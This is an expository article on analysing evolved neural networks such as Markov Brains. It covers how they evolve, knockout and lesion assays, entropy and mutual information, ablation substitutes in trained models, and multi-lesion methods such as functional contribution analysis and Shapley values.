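# Reverse-engineering evolved neural networks: knockouts, transfer entropy and state-space analysis

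## Evolved neural networks and the question of how they work

An evolved neural network is an artificial neural network that a program has produced by repeated mutation and selection. The experimenter chooses the building blocks, the possible mutations and a way of scoring performance on a task, but evolution determines the wiring and often the function of each component. In conventional training, an engineer fixes the architecture in advance, and an algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the connections. The evolutionary approach, called neuroevolution, is decades old. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) cites a 1988 paper in which Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi described networks that learned to collect food in an artificial environment.

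Nobody designs the wiring of an evolved neural network, so learning how a successful one does its task requires analyzing the finished network. Tehrani-Saleh (2021), in *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico*, gives two reasons to do this. Correcting or improving a mechanism requires some understanding of it, and evolved circuits may help explain biological ones. Small evolved networks are also convenient for testing methods of analysis, because an experimenter can record every neuron without noise and delete any component at will, whereas a neuroscientist usually has noisy recordings from some of the neurons.

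### How a network evolves

A genetic algorithm evolves the networks. It keeps a population of genomes, each a string of numbers that encodes one network. In each of thousands of generations, it decodes every genome into a network, scores the network on the task (this score is its fitness), makes more copies of the genomes with higher fitness, and mutates the copies.

Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018), in *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, used settings that are typical of the field. Each population had 100 genomes, and each genome started as 5,000 random bytes. Point mutations, which change a single byte, occurred at a rate of 0.5%, deletions of a stretch of genome at 2%, and duplications at 5%. Parents reproduced in proportion to their fitness ("roulette wheel" selection), a 5% elite carried over, and genomes did not exchange material. Runs lasted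 10,000 generations according to the paper's text, but 2,000 according to its table of settings.

*Markov Brains*, a technical introduction by Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), describes how a genome turns into a network. The program reads the genome from left to right and looks for start codons, pairs of numbers that mark the beginning of a gene. Each gene specifies one gate, a unit that reads some neurons at one time step and writes to others at the next. The numbers after the start codon give, in order, how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which neurons it reads, which it writes to, and how its outputs depend on its inputs. A given start codon, such as the bytes 42, 213, turns up by chance only once in 65,536 pairs, so experimenters plant four in each initial genome to get evolution going. Most of the genome codes for nothing. Genes can also overlap, so one mutation can alter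 two gates.

Networks can also be encoded directly, so that mutations act on the network itself rather than on a genome. But Hintze and colleagues regard direct encodings as fragile, and all the earlier Markov Brain software used genomes. The choice of encoding is still a research topic, and the 2026 paper on L-systems compares an encoding by growth rules with a plain matrix of connections.

Chance strongly affects the results, so experimenters repeat the whole procedure many times from different random genomes. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues ran 100 populations and kept one top-scoring genotype from each; 75 of the 100 did the task perfectly. With a similar set-up, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, obtained 98 perfect networks out of 100. Replicates help experimenters distinguish features that recur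 across solutions from accidents of one lineage. Unevolved networks provide a useful baseline. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, scored 100,000 random genomes for each of two network types and found that high fitness was very rare, so the good performance at the end of their runs came from selection rather than luck in the starting population.

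### One update of a Markov Brain

Most of the networks in these experiments are Markov Brains, which are evolvable networks of binary neurons connected by logic gates. The genome encodes the gates, and the gates compute the next state of each neuron, which is stored as a 0 (quiescent) or a 1 (firing). The name refers to the Markov property, meaning that the network's next state depends on its present state and not on any earlier state.

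One update, from time t to time t+1, goes as follows.

1. The environment writes the current stimulus into the sensory neurons and overwrites whatever they held before.
2. Every gate reads its input neurons and finds the row of its lookup table that matches what it has read.
3. All gates write their outputs at the same moment into the next state of the network. A neuron that receives no 1 from any gate becomes 0.
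4. The program reads the output neurons and takes their values as the network's answer or as the agent's next movement.

The experimenter decides how many updates to run for each new stimulus. This number matters because a signal that must pass through two gates in succession needs two updates to arrive.

A gate with n inputs and m outputs has a table of 2ⁿ rows and 2ᵐ columns. Each entry is the probability of one output pattern given one input pattern, and each row sums to 1. In a deterministic gate, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The two motion-detection experiments allowed only deterministic gates with two inputs and one output. Such a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each of four input patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. These include AND, OR, XOR (which outputs 1 when its inputs differ), NOT, COPY and two gates with constant output.

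Several gates can write to the same neuron. In the binary version, the neuron takes the OR of the incoming values, so a single 1 makes it fire. Newer software sums the outputs, and binary gates then treat any value above zero as a 1. This gives the same result as OR when all outputs are 0 or 1.

For example, let A and B be sensory neurons and C a hidden one. The first gate computes A AND B and writes the result to C. A second gate copies C back into C. If A and B both fire at time t while C is silent, the first gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, and the OR of the two makes C fire at t+1. If A and B then fall silent, the first gate outputs 0, but the copy gate outputs 1, so C keeps firing. Without the copy gate, C would return to 0 after one step. Because of the Markov property, a Markov Brain can keep information only if some gate writes the value back at every update, into the same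 neuron or another one.

Hintze and colleagues suggest thinking of a Markov Brain as a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a limited number of states according to its input. A network with 16 neurons, the usual size in these experiments, has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible states, so an experimenter can write out a complete lookup table for it.

A second family is evolved recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, so that earlier activity influences later activity. Marstaller and colleagues evolved such networks alongside Markov Brains, with the same kind of genome and 16 nodes, to control an agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The networks' hidden neurons hold values between −1 and 1. At each step, a neuron's new value is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, and both the weights and the wiring evolve.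 After 10,000 generations, 18 of 200 Markov Brain runs had reached a perfect score, while none of the 200 tanh network runs had. The best tanh network got 77 of 80 trials right, and the average for these networks was still rising. Mutations affect the two kinds of gate very differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which type evolves faster. Continuous-time recurrent networks replace the discrete steps with a differential equation for each neuron.

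### Two test tasks

Each of the two tasks that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used has a textbook solution in neuroscience, so an analyst can compare the evolved circuits with it.

In visual motion detection, two adjacent sensors each report whether a stimulus is present, at two successive time steps. The network has to say whether something moved in the "preferred" direction, in the opposite "null" direction, or in neither. The classic model is the Reichardt detector, which Werner Reichardt and Bernhard Hassenstein proposed in the 1950s. An object that moves from the first sensor to the second excites the first one slightly earlier. The detector delays the first signal and multiplies it by the second, so that the product is high only if the two arrive together. A mirror-image half does the same for the opposite direction, and the detector subtracts one product from the other. Written with n₁ and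 n₂ for the sensors, the output is

n₁(t) · n₂(t+1) − n₂(t) · n₁(t+1),

which is +1 for the preferred direction, −1 for the null direction and 0 otherwise.

Two binary sensors at two time steps give 16 input patterns. Under the formula, three are preferred (10→01, 10→11 and 11→01, with the first sensor's bit written first), three are null (the mirror images of the preferred patterns), and the other ten count as stationary. The stationary class is a catch-all that includes an unlit retina and an object that appears from nowhere. A figure caption in Tehrani-Saleh and Adami lists 00→10 as a preferred pattern instead of 10→11. This is probably a misprint, since the formula gives 0 for 00→10 and the paper's own null patterns include the mirror image of 10→11.

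The network answers with two output neurons, which both fire for a preferred pattern, one for a stationary pattern and neither for a null pattern. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues had tried other codes in preliminary runs and kept the one that evolved most easily. A stationary pattern has two correct answers, because either output neuron may be the one that fires. A correct answer earned 10 points for a preferred or null pattern and 3 for a stationary one, to balance the classes. The experimenters rescaled the maximum of 90 points to 100, so a network that always answered "stationary" would get 33. In the 2020 version, the network updates once after the first input and twice after the second, which leaves room for one delay, one multiplication and one subtraction.

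The sound localization task uses two sensors as ears. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and the lag depends on the angle. In Lloyd Jeffress's 1948 model, the signals from the two ears travel through chains of delays towards each other and meet at an array of detector neurons. A detector fires only when both signals reach it together, so the position of the firing detector indicates the angle. The experiment reduces this to five sound sources. Each presents the two sensors with a sequence three time steps long, in which one ear's signal leads, lags or coincides with the other's. The network updates once after each step and has five output neurons, one for each angle. The task consists of five trials, and 71 of 100 populations produced a network that got all of them right.

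Both tasks require some memory, since the input at the last time step does not determine the answer. The genetic algorithm selects networks only by their score, so they don't have to use the textbook mechanism for either task.

### Why the result is hard to read

A circuit designed by a person comes with a plan, whereas a connection in an evolved circuit is there because a mutation added it and the lineage survived, so it need not be useful. Extra gates carried no penalty in the 2018 experiment, and duplications were more frequent than deletions, so networks could accumulate parts that were idle or redundant. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues found that gates with no apparent contribution outnumbered those the networks needed. Some of these extra gates may protect the network against further mutations, which makes it even harder to decide what counts as part of the mechanism.

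The solutions also differ from run to run. Among the 75 perfect motion detectors, some depend on two gates and others on as many as ten, and their logic and wiring differ. An explanation of one network therefore does not carry over to the next, and the Reichardt circuit is only a first guess at how any of them works.

Complete knowledge of a network's gates may not explain how it works. Marstaller and colleagues studied a Markov Brain that played the falling-block game perfectly. They fed its full transition table to a logic analyser, a program that reduces such tables to compact Boolean formulas, and obtained an exact formula for each of the eight neurons the network used. The formulas predict every step the network takes, but they do not make clear how it tells a large block from a small one. Marstaller and colleagues call such designs "epistemically opaque", a term from Paul Humphreys.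 They add that nobody should count on finding a shorter description, because finding the smallest equivalent circuit is believed to be computationally intractable.

Tehrani-Saleh accepts that evolved networks can be opaque in this sense but is more hopeful about what analysis can recover, and points to knockouts, transfer entropy and the study of state transitions. These techniques are used to answer different questions, and Tehrani-Saleh concedes that the use of such techniques is "still in its infancy".

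Knockouts test which parts of a network matter to its fitness. The experimenter removes a component or fixes its value, then measures fitness again. If fitness drops, the network relied on the component in some way, but the drop doesn't show what the component was doing.

Transfer entropy is used to trace where information goes in a working network. It tests, from recordings, whether the past of one neuron helps predict the next state of another. The results can suggest a route from a sensor to an output, but they cannot by themselves show that the network uses the information travelling along it, since information may reach a neuron that no output depends on.

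The remaining question is what procedure the network carries out, meaning what it stores after the first input, how the second input changes that, and when the answer is fixed. To answer it, the analyst maps the states the whole network passes through. This map does not show the individual gates, and two circuits with quite different wiring may turn out to follow the same steps.

### Entropy and information

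The second question needs a measure of information. The standard one comes from Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and starts from uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with heads on both sides 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

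I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. It has the same value in both directions, so it can show that two neurons are related but not which of them influences the other. Conditional mutual information applies the same idea when a third variable W is already known:

I(X;Y|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Y,W).

An AND gate makes a convenient example. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Z = X AND Y. Then Z is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Now suppose that X is known. If X is 0, Z must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If X is 1, Z equals Y, which is a fair coin, and 1 bit remains. The average is H(Z|X) = 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is

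I(X;Z) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

Suppose instead that Y is known beforehand. The uncertainty about Z is then 0.5 bits, by the same reasoning with X and Y exchanged. Learning X removes all of it, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0.5 bits. X therefore gives more information about Z when Y is already known than when it is not. The 0.31 bits from Y alone and the 0.5 bits that X adds once Y is known sum to the full 0.81 bits of Z.

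To estimate the probabilities for a real network, Marstaller and colleagues let the agent perform its task, recorded all 16 nodes and the state of the environment at every time step, and counted how often each combination occurred. A combination that never occurred got a probability of zero, even if the network could have reached it. With only five trials, as in sound localization, this seriously limits how the results can be interpreted.

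### The change detector

The first example is a designed circuit, because the evolved ones are too tangled to start with. It is a change detector with three neurons, small enough to follow by hand, and it reports whether its input has just changed. It is built from two of the 16 gates that the evolved motion detectors could use.

The sensor S receives a new random bit at every time step, 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of all earlier bits. A copy gate stores the bit in a memory neuron M:

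M(t+1) = S(t).

A comparison gate reads S and M and writes to the output neuron D:

D(t+1) = S(t) XOR M(t).

Because M(t) holds the previous input S(t−1), D fires at t+1 exactly when S(t) and S(t−1) differ. The answer arrives one step after the input that caused it. With M and D at 0 to begin with, a short run looks like this:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
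| M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the bottom row at time 2 marks the change from 0 to 1 between times 0 and 1. The circuit's fitness is the share of time steps on which D is correct, starting when the second input arrives.

A variant of the circuit has a second comparison gate, identical to the first. It reads the same two neurons, S and M, and also writes to D, where the OR rule combines the two outputs.

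## Removing one component at a time

In a Markov Brain, the component that a knockout removes is usually a gate. The assay that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami applied to their evolved networks works like this:

1. Run the intact network on all trials and record its fitness.
2. Delete one gate, along with its connections to the neurons it reads and writes.
3. Run the altered network on the same trials, from the same starting state, and record its fitness again.
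4. Restore the gate and repeat the test with the next one, until every gate has had its turn.
5. Call a gate essential if fitness fell without it, and redundant if fitness stayed the same.

A network with eight gates needs nine fitness measurements, one for the intact network and one for each removal. If all gates are deterministic, one run per trial is enough, and any drop in fitness is due to the removal. Networks with probabilistic gates need repeated runs, because their scores vary by chance.

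Under the OR rule, removing a gate has the same effect as making it always output 0. The neuron it wrote to loses only the 1s that no other gate supplies.

The intact change detector is correct on 100% of the scored steps. Without the copy gate, M stays at 0 and the comparison gate computes S(t) XOR 0, which equals S(t), so the output repeats the input one step late. The right answer is S(t) XOR S(t−1), so this output is correct only when S(t−1) was 0, and accuracy falls to 50%. Fixing M at 1 instead turns the output into NOT S(t), which is correct only when S(t−1) was 1, so accuracy is again 50%. Without the comparison gate, D never fires, which is correct only when the input has not changed, also half the time. Both gates are therefore essential, since removing either one reduces accuracy to the 50% expected by chance.

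### Fixing neurons and table entries

A finer test fixes the value of a neuron instead of deleting a gate. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, used this test on simulated agents that evolved to navigate a maze of walls and doors. Each agent had 12 binary neurons: six sensors, four internal neurons and two motors. Its probabilistic gates each had up to four inputs and three outputs.

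Edlund and colleagues applied four knockouts to each neuron. Under "always read 0", every gate that reads the neuron receives a 0, whatever the neuron holds, and "always read 1" does the same with a 1. Under "always write 0" and "always write 1", the fixed value replaces whatever the gates try to write into the neuron. In the change detector, the four knockouts give these accuracies:

| Neuron | Always read 0 | Always read 1 | Always write 0 | Always write 1 |
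|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (sensor) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| M (memory) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D (output) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A write knockout does not affect a sensor, because the environment sets the sensor's value at every step. A read knockout can affect a motor neuron only if a gate reads that neuron. In the best maze network, one motor neuron also fed back into itself and served as memory for the current direction of travel.

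The two read knockouts also distinguish neurons that carry information from neurons that supply a constant. Suppose the change detector has another neuron, K, which starts at 1, and a gate with constant output keeps it there. An AND gate that reads S and K replaces the copy gate and writes to M. As long as K is 1, the AND gate passes S on unchanged. Reading K as 1 therefore leaves accuracy at 100%, while reading K as 0 forces M to 0 and lowers accuracy to 50%. A loss under only one of the two read knockouts indicates a constant, which evolved networks use to select particular rows of a gate's table. A neuron that stores or processes information, such as M, causes a loss under both.

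A one-sided loss shows only that a constant would serve the task as well as the neuron's real values. Checking whether the neuron is actually constant requires a recording.

Edlund and colleagues found that only one of the four internal neurons in their best maze network affected fitness. The other three had connections but no measurable use, though they may have been useful earlier in evolution. Each doorway in the maze contained a signal about the direction of the next door, which an agent had to remember after leaving the doorway. No agent could exceed 70% of the maximum fitness without using this signal, so a high score implied its use. But knockouts showed that one agent used the signal even though its fitness didn't exceed 60% of the maximum.

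Deleting a whole gate from these networks sometimes caused no loss because another gate did the same job. Edlund and colleagues therefore also knocked out single entries in the gates' lookup tables. Each entry comes from a number in the genome, and they replaced that number with 0 or 255, the lowest and highest possible values. Each entry corresponds to one output for one input pattern. Given that pattern, 0 makes the output as unlikely as the encoding allows, and 255 gives it the greatest possible weight.

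The comparison gate of the change detector has four rows, one for each combination of S and M, and each combination occurs on a quarter of the steps. Reversing the output in any one row lowers accuracy to 75%. In an evolved gate, some rows may never be used, and changing those rows does not lower accuracy. Edlund and colleagues therefore interpreted the losses alongside the distribution of inputs that each gate received. In their best network, nine of the 17 gates were useful, including two pairs of redundant gates.

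When gates are probabilistic, the baseline score must be measured as carefully as the knockout scores. An agent can score well by correctly guessing the position of the next door several times in a row, and the top scorer in a population probably got lucky this way. In the run that Edlund and colleagues describe most closely, the top scorer almost always did worse on ten new mazes than on the maze used for selection. An analyst who used the selection score as the baseline could therefore see a drop in score after removing a gate that does nothing. To avoid this, the intact and altered networks should run on the same new mazes, several times on each.

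### Essential gates in evolved circuits

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami applied the gate assay to every network that had reached perfect fitness. Their results for the two tasks were:

| Task | Perfect networks | Gates per network: mean (range) | Essential gates: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 98 of 100 | 7.92 (4–17) | 5.23 |
| Sound localization | 71 of 100 | 9.14 (6–15) | 7.13 |

Networks used more gates for sound localization than for motion detection, and a larger share of those gates was essential (78% versus 66%). The number of essential gates varied less between networks than the total number of gates, especially for motion detection, where the standard deviations were 1.31 for essential gates and 2.48 for all gates.

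In the earlier motion-detection experiment, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues found an average of 4.82 essential gates, close to the later figure. But most gates in that experiment were redundant, whereas the 2020 averages imply fewer than three redundant gates per network. This is probably because the 2020 totals exclude duplicates, which are gates with the same inputs and output as another gate.

The smallest circuit that works may contain more gates than the number found essential by removing one gate at a time. When two gates can stand in for each other, neither counts as essential in this assay, although the network needs one of them. A motion detector with two essential gates may therefore need more than two gates to do its task.

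The same six gate types were the most common among both essential and redundant gates: NOR, OR-NOT, AND-NOT, NOT, COPY and EQU. (OR-NOT and AND-NOT negate one of their two inputs, and EQU outputs 1 when its inputs are equal.) Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues suggest that these gates may be the easiest to add without disturbing the rest of the network, or that the redundant ones may be spares for essential gates of the same type. The counts alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

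To find out why the circuits were so large, the researchers started evolution again from a simple Reichardt motion detector that they had written by hand. It had perfect fitness, so no mutation could improve its score. After 100 runs under the same protocol, its descendants had more essential gates than it did. They should have stayed simple if the first networks were large only because of accidents in their early history.

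The experimenters then tested whether the extra gates protected the networks against mutation. They measured a network's mutational sensitivity as the sum of the fitness losses from removing each gate on its own. For the change detector, this is 50 + 50 = 100 percentage points. In the variant with two comparison gates, removing the copy gate still lowers fitness by 50 points, but removing either comparison gate has no effect, so the sum falls to 50. The larger circuit is no more accurate, but its offspring are more likely to survive the loss of a gate.

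The evolved descendants were generally less sensitive than the hand-written detector, which supports the idea that selection favoured robustness. Some were more sensitive, and in the dissertation Tehrani-Saleh suggests that these networks may be robust against several mutations at once, or that part of the growth was not adaptive. The measure also covers only gate deletions, while most mutations in the experiment changed a gate's wiring or logic, or had no effect. Tehrani-Saleh expects that a lower mutation rate or a penalty for each gate would have produced simpler circuits.

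### The value put in place of the missing signal

Every knockout replaces the signal it removes with another value. Deleting a gate in a Markov Brain sets its output to 0. Researchers working on trained networks usually call the procedure ablation, and they have compared several substitutes. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes four: zero, the component's average value over a set of inputs, its value on another input (resampling), and the constant that does the least damage (optimal ablation). It warns that substituting zero can cause disruptions that never arise in normal operation.

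The difference between zero and the average becomes clear when a component's output on input x is split into two parts,

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average output and δ(x) is the variation around it. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only δ(x). The neuron K has an average of 1 and no variation. Setting it to 0 halves the accuracy of the change detector, and setting it to its average does nothing. Both results are correct, since the circuit needs K to be 1 but gets no information from it.

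Mean ablation is awkward for binary neurons. The average of M is 0.5, and the comparison gate's table has no row for that value. Resampling avoids this by giving M its value from a randomly chosen time step. D is then correct half the time, as it is when M is fixed at 0 or 1. A binary neuron has so few possible substitutes that the analyst can try them all and check whether the results agree.

In trained networks, the choice of substitute value often changes the size of the measured effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports results for single ablations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. The score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with averages. *Beyond Importance* (2026) describes a test of factual recall in the same model. The same group of components ranked first with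 zeros and with averages, but the size of the effect again differed.

In some cases, the choice of substitute hardly matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a small language model by overwriting some of its connection weights, and zeros gave nearly the same result as the average weight because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. This suggests checking how far a component's average is from zero before worrying about which substitute to use.

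A substitute can also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions push a network's activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later stages of the network. But it can switch on normally inactive pathways, and the resulting behaviour may appear to confirm a hypothesis about a mechanism the network does not use on its own.

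Knocking out a binary neuron can also create a combination of values that never occurs in the working network, even though each value is legal by itself. With K fixed at 0, the AND gate reads rows of its table that the intact circuit never uses. In an evolved gate, selection has not shaped such rows, so the loss may depend on whatever entries they happen to contain.

Some places in a network may also be sensitive to any disturbance, whatever the component there computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. They replaced the output of one block, a large processing unit, with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 images. They then applied a disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled it across the block's output channels so that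 it no longer matched what the block had computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled disturbance did almost the same damage as the real ablation. Averaged over the blocks, the difference lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In another image classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, so the method can detect a difference where one exists. Ablating a block in the smallest MambaVision model did only 0.34 points of damage on average, which left little room for a difference. Even so, an analyst who ranked these blocks by damage would mostly be ranking their positions.

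### The trials and the score

A knockout can only reveal a component's role on the trials that the experimenter runs. In motion detection, the trials cover all 16 input patterns. But every trial starts with all neurons silent, so a gate that clears activity left over from a previous stimulus would have nothing to do and would count as redundant. The sound task's trials cover only five of the 64 possible input sequences.

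Short samples can also distort the comparison between components. The example run of the change detector contains four scored answers, three of which report a change. On this run, accuracy is 50% without the copy gate and 25% without the comparison gate, because a silent output is right once. The comparison gate therefore looks more important, although over a long run removing either gate lowers accuracy by the same amount.

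The measured effect of removing a gate also depends on how the score weights errors. In the motion task, with the maximum rescaled to 100, an error on a stationary pattern lowers the score by 3.3 points and an error on a preferred or null pattern lowers it by 11.1. A gate counts as essential whether its removal causes a single error of either kind or a complete breakdown. The descendants of the hand-written detector could therefore have more essential gates and still be less sensitive to losing one. A network with no gates would score 33, because two silent output neurons are the correct answer to the three null patterns.

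Removing a gate can change a network's behaviour without changing its score. If the removal only switches the response to a stationary pattern from one output neuron to the other, the answer is still correct and the gate counts as redundant.

A finer score detects more differences, but they need interpreting. Kousar and Zia found no clear difference between real and shuffled disturbances in MambaVision when they measured accuracy or the correct label's rank among the 1,000 possible labels. They did find small differences for particular blocks when they measured the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. They attribute these to changes in the network's confidence rather than in its evidence for the label.

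### Importance and function

A component whose removal causes a large loss may do something quite general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this in five language models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they removed the set of components that seemed to matter most by setting its activity to zero. As a control, they removed random sets with the same size and mix of component types. The chosen sets were important for most tasks, since removing them did more damage than removing the random ones.

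They were much less specific. Removing the set for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the sets for the other tasks. A second method of choosing the components gave a gap of 5.4 points. The sets overlapped heavily, and many of their members were large blocks that the models used for every task. Sets of individual neurons were more specific, but the neurons that mattered varied greatly between examples of the same task. The main conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced the zeros with averages. Their experiments removed sets rather than single components, but a single component can also be important without being specific to the task. In the change detector, the gate that keeps K at 1 is essential but plays no part in comparing the inputs.

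The pattern of errors is more informative about function than the total score. Removing either gate of the change detector lowers the score by 50 percentage points, but the errors occur on different steps. Without the copy gate, the circuit is wrong whenever the previous input was 1, because it can no longer access that input. Without the comparison gate, it is wrong whenever the input has changed, because it no longer responds. An analyst can make the same comparison for an evolved motion detector by keeping the answers to all 16 patterns after each knockout, instead of only the total score.

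## Removing components in combination

Removing one gate at a time misses gates that can stand in for each other, such as the two comparison gates in the variant of the change detector. Removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy, but if both are removed, the output neuron never fires and accuracy falls to 50%. An analyst who tested only single removals could wrongly conclude that both gates are redundant and delete them.

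### Interaction between two knockouts

To detect masking, the analyst removes two components together and compares the joint loss with the two single losses. Let L(A) be the fitness lost by removing component A, and L(A,B) the fitness lost by removing A and B together. The interaction between the two knockouts is

J(A,B) = L(A,B) − L(A) − L(B).

In the change detector and its variant, the losses in percentage points are:

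| Circuit and pair | L(A) | L(B) | L(A,B) | J(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: copy gate and comparison gate | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Variant: the two comparison gates | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Variant: copy gate and one comparison gate | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A positive interaction means that each component can compensate for the loss of the other. A negative one means that the two depend on each other, so once one is removed, removing the other does no further damage. (Some researchers call such pairs synergistic, but synergy has a different meaning in information measures.) An interaction of zero means only that the losses add up, which can happen even if one component depends on the other. In the last row, the comparison gate reads the value that the copy gate stores, but the spare comparison gate hides this dependence.

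A network with n components has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so testing every pair of eight gates requires 28 joint knockouts. Pairwise knockouts can still miss redundancy. If a detector has three identical comparison gates, removing any one or two of them does not affect performance, so every pairwise interaction between them is zero, but removing all three stops the detector from working.

### Command neurons in evolved foragers

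Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel-Aviv University developed methods for combined knockouts, or multiple lesions, and tested them on evolved agents that search for food. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) describes these agents. Each agent lived for 150 steps in a walled grid with food in one corner and poison everywhere. It could sense only its own cell and the three cells ahead, and could tell food from poison only in the cell it stood on. Its network had 15 to 50 binary neurons, with evolved connection strengths and no fixed architecture. Fitness was the food eaten minus the poison eaten, divided by the food available.

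Successful agents switched between exploring, when they walked in straight lines and ignored items to the side, and grazing, when they turned towards nearby items and stayed in a small area. The researchers fixed the activity of neurons and found that one controlled the switch. With this neuron always on, the agent explored wherever it was, and with the neuron always off, it grazed. Neurobiologists call a cell that triggers a whole pattern of behaviour in this way a "command neuron", and they have found such cells in crayfish, lobsters and the sea slug *Aplysia*.

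Fixing the neuron revealed its role but not what determined its activity. Some agents had a sensor for their position in the grid, and their command neuron fired outside the food zone and was silent inside it. When the experimenters moved the food, the neuron kept responding to the old location and fitness fell almost to zero. Other agents had no position sensor, and their command neuron served as a short-term memory. Eating silenced it, and it started firing again after a variable delay that averaged about five steps. When the food moved, this neuron's activity followed it to the new location.

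Single lesions can also be misleading, as one agent without a position sensor shows. The experimenters fixed each interneuron (a neuron that is neither sensor nor motor) at its average activity, one at a time. Fitness dropped significantly only when they fixed the command neuron. But the agent also needed the other interneurons as a group, because their combined, fluctuating activity drives the command neuron's memory, and a constant signal could not replace it.

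Not all agents had a command neuron. Agents that had to find food in the middle of the grid also switched between modes, but no single neuron was responsible for the switching.

### Functional contribution analysis

Testing every pair, triple and larger set quickly becomes impractical. Ruppin's group therefore looked for a way to predict the effect of any lesion from a limited number of measurements. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) described an early version, and *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) presented the method as functional contribution analysis.

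In the 2000 version, each neuron i has a contribution cᵢ, and the absolute values of the contributions sum to 1. A lesion is a list m of zeros and ones, with mᵢ = 0 if neuron i is out of action and mᵢ = 1 if it is intact. The predicted performance is

f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m_Nc_N),

where f is a smooth curve that never decreases. The best contributions and curve are those that minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual performance, averaged over all 2ᴺ possible lesions. In practice, the analyst works with a sample:

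1. Lesion different sets of neurons and record each performance as a fraction of the intact network's performance.
2. Give the neurons random contributions.
3. With the contributions fixed, fit the curve f to the measurements.
4. With f fixed, adjust the contributions to reduce the error, and rescale them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.

The researchers first tested the new method on a hand-built network of ten neurons with redundancy and feedback. Lesioning one neuron at a time failed to show the importance of three neurons that could substitute for one another. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no significant effect. The new method identified both cases correctly after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesions. On a test set of 230 lesions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.998 with actual performance.

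They then analysed three evolved foragers. The command neuron had a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons had almost none in the agent with a position sensor, but large contributions in the two agents whose memory relied on feedback from the motors. Predictions for 100 test lesions correlated with actual performance at 0.992 or better in all three networks. Because these lesions ranged from no damage to complete destruction, the correlation could be this high even if predictions for light damage were poor.

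In the 2003 paper, the method predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion results did. It also identified the individual connections that accounted for most of the function.

However, one number per neuron is not always enough. Suppose a signal can reach the output by two routes, one through gates A₁ and B₁ and the other through A₂ and B₂. The network works if A₁ and B₁ are intact, or if A₂ and B₂ are, but not with only A₁ and A₂ or only B₁ and B₂. The contributions a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ would then both have to be larger than a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, which is impossible because the first two sums and the last two have the same total. Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, reported the same kind of limitation in practice. More complex evolved controllers needed extra contributions for groups of neurons before the predictions became accurate.

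The fitted contributions may not be unique either. In the variant change detector, any set of positive contributions fits every lesion perfectly as long as the copy gate's contribution is larger than each comparison gate's, so the copy gate's share could be 40% or 90%.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value removes this ambiguity. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among members who contribute unequally. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to lesion data under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), treating the network's components as the group's members and its performance as the earnings.

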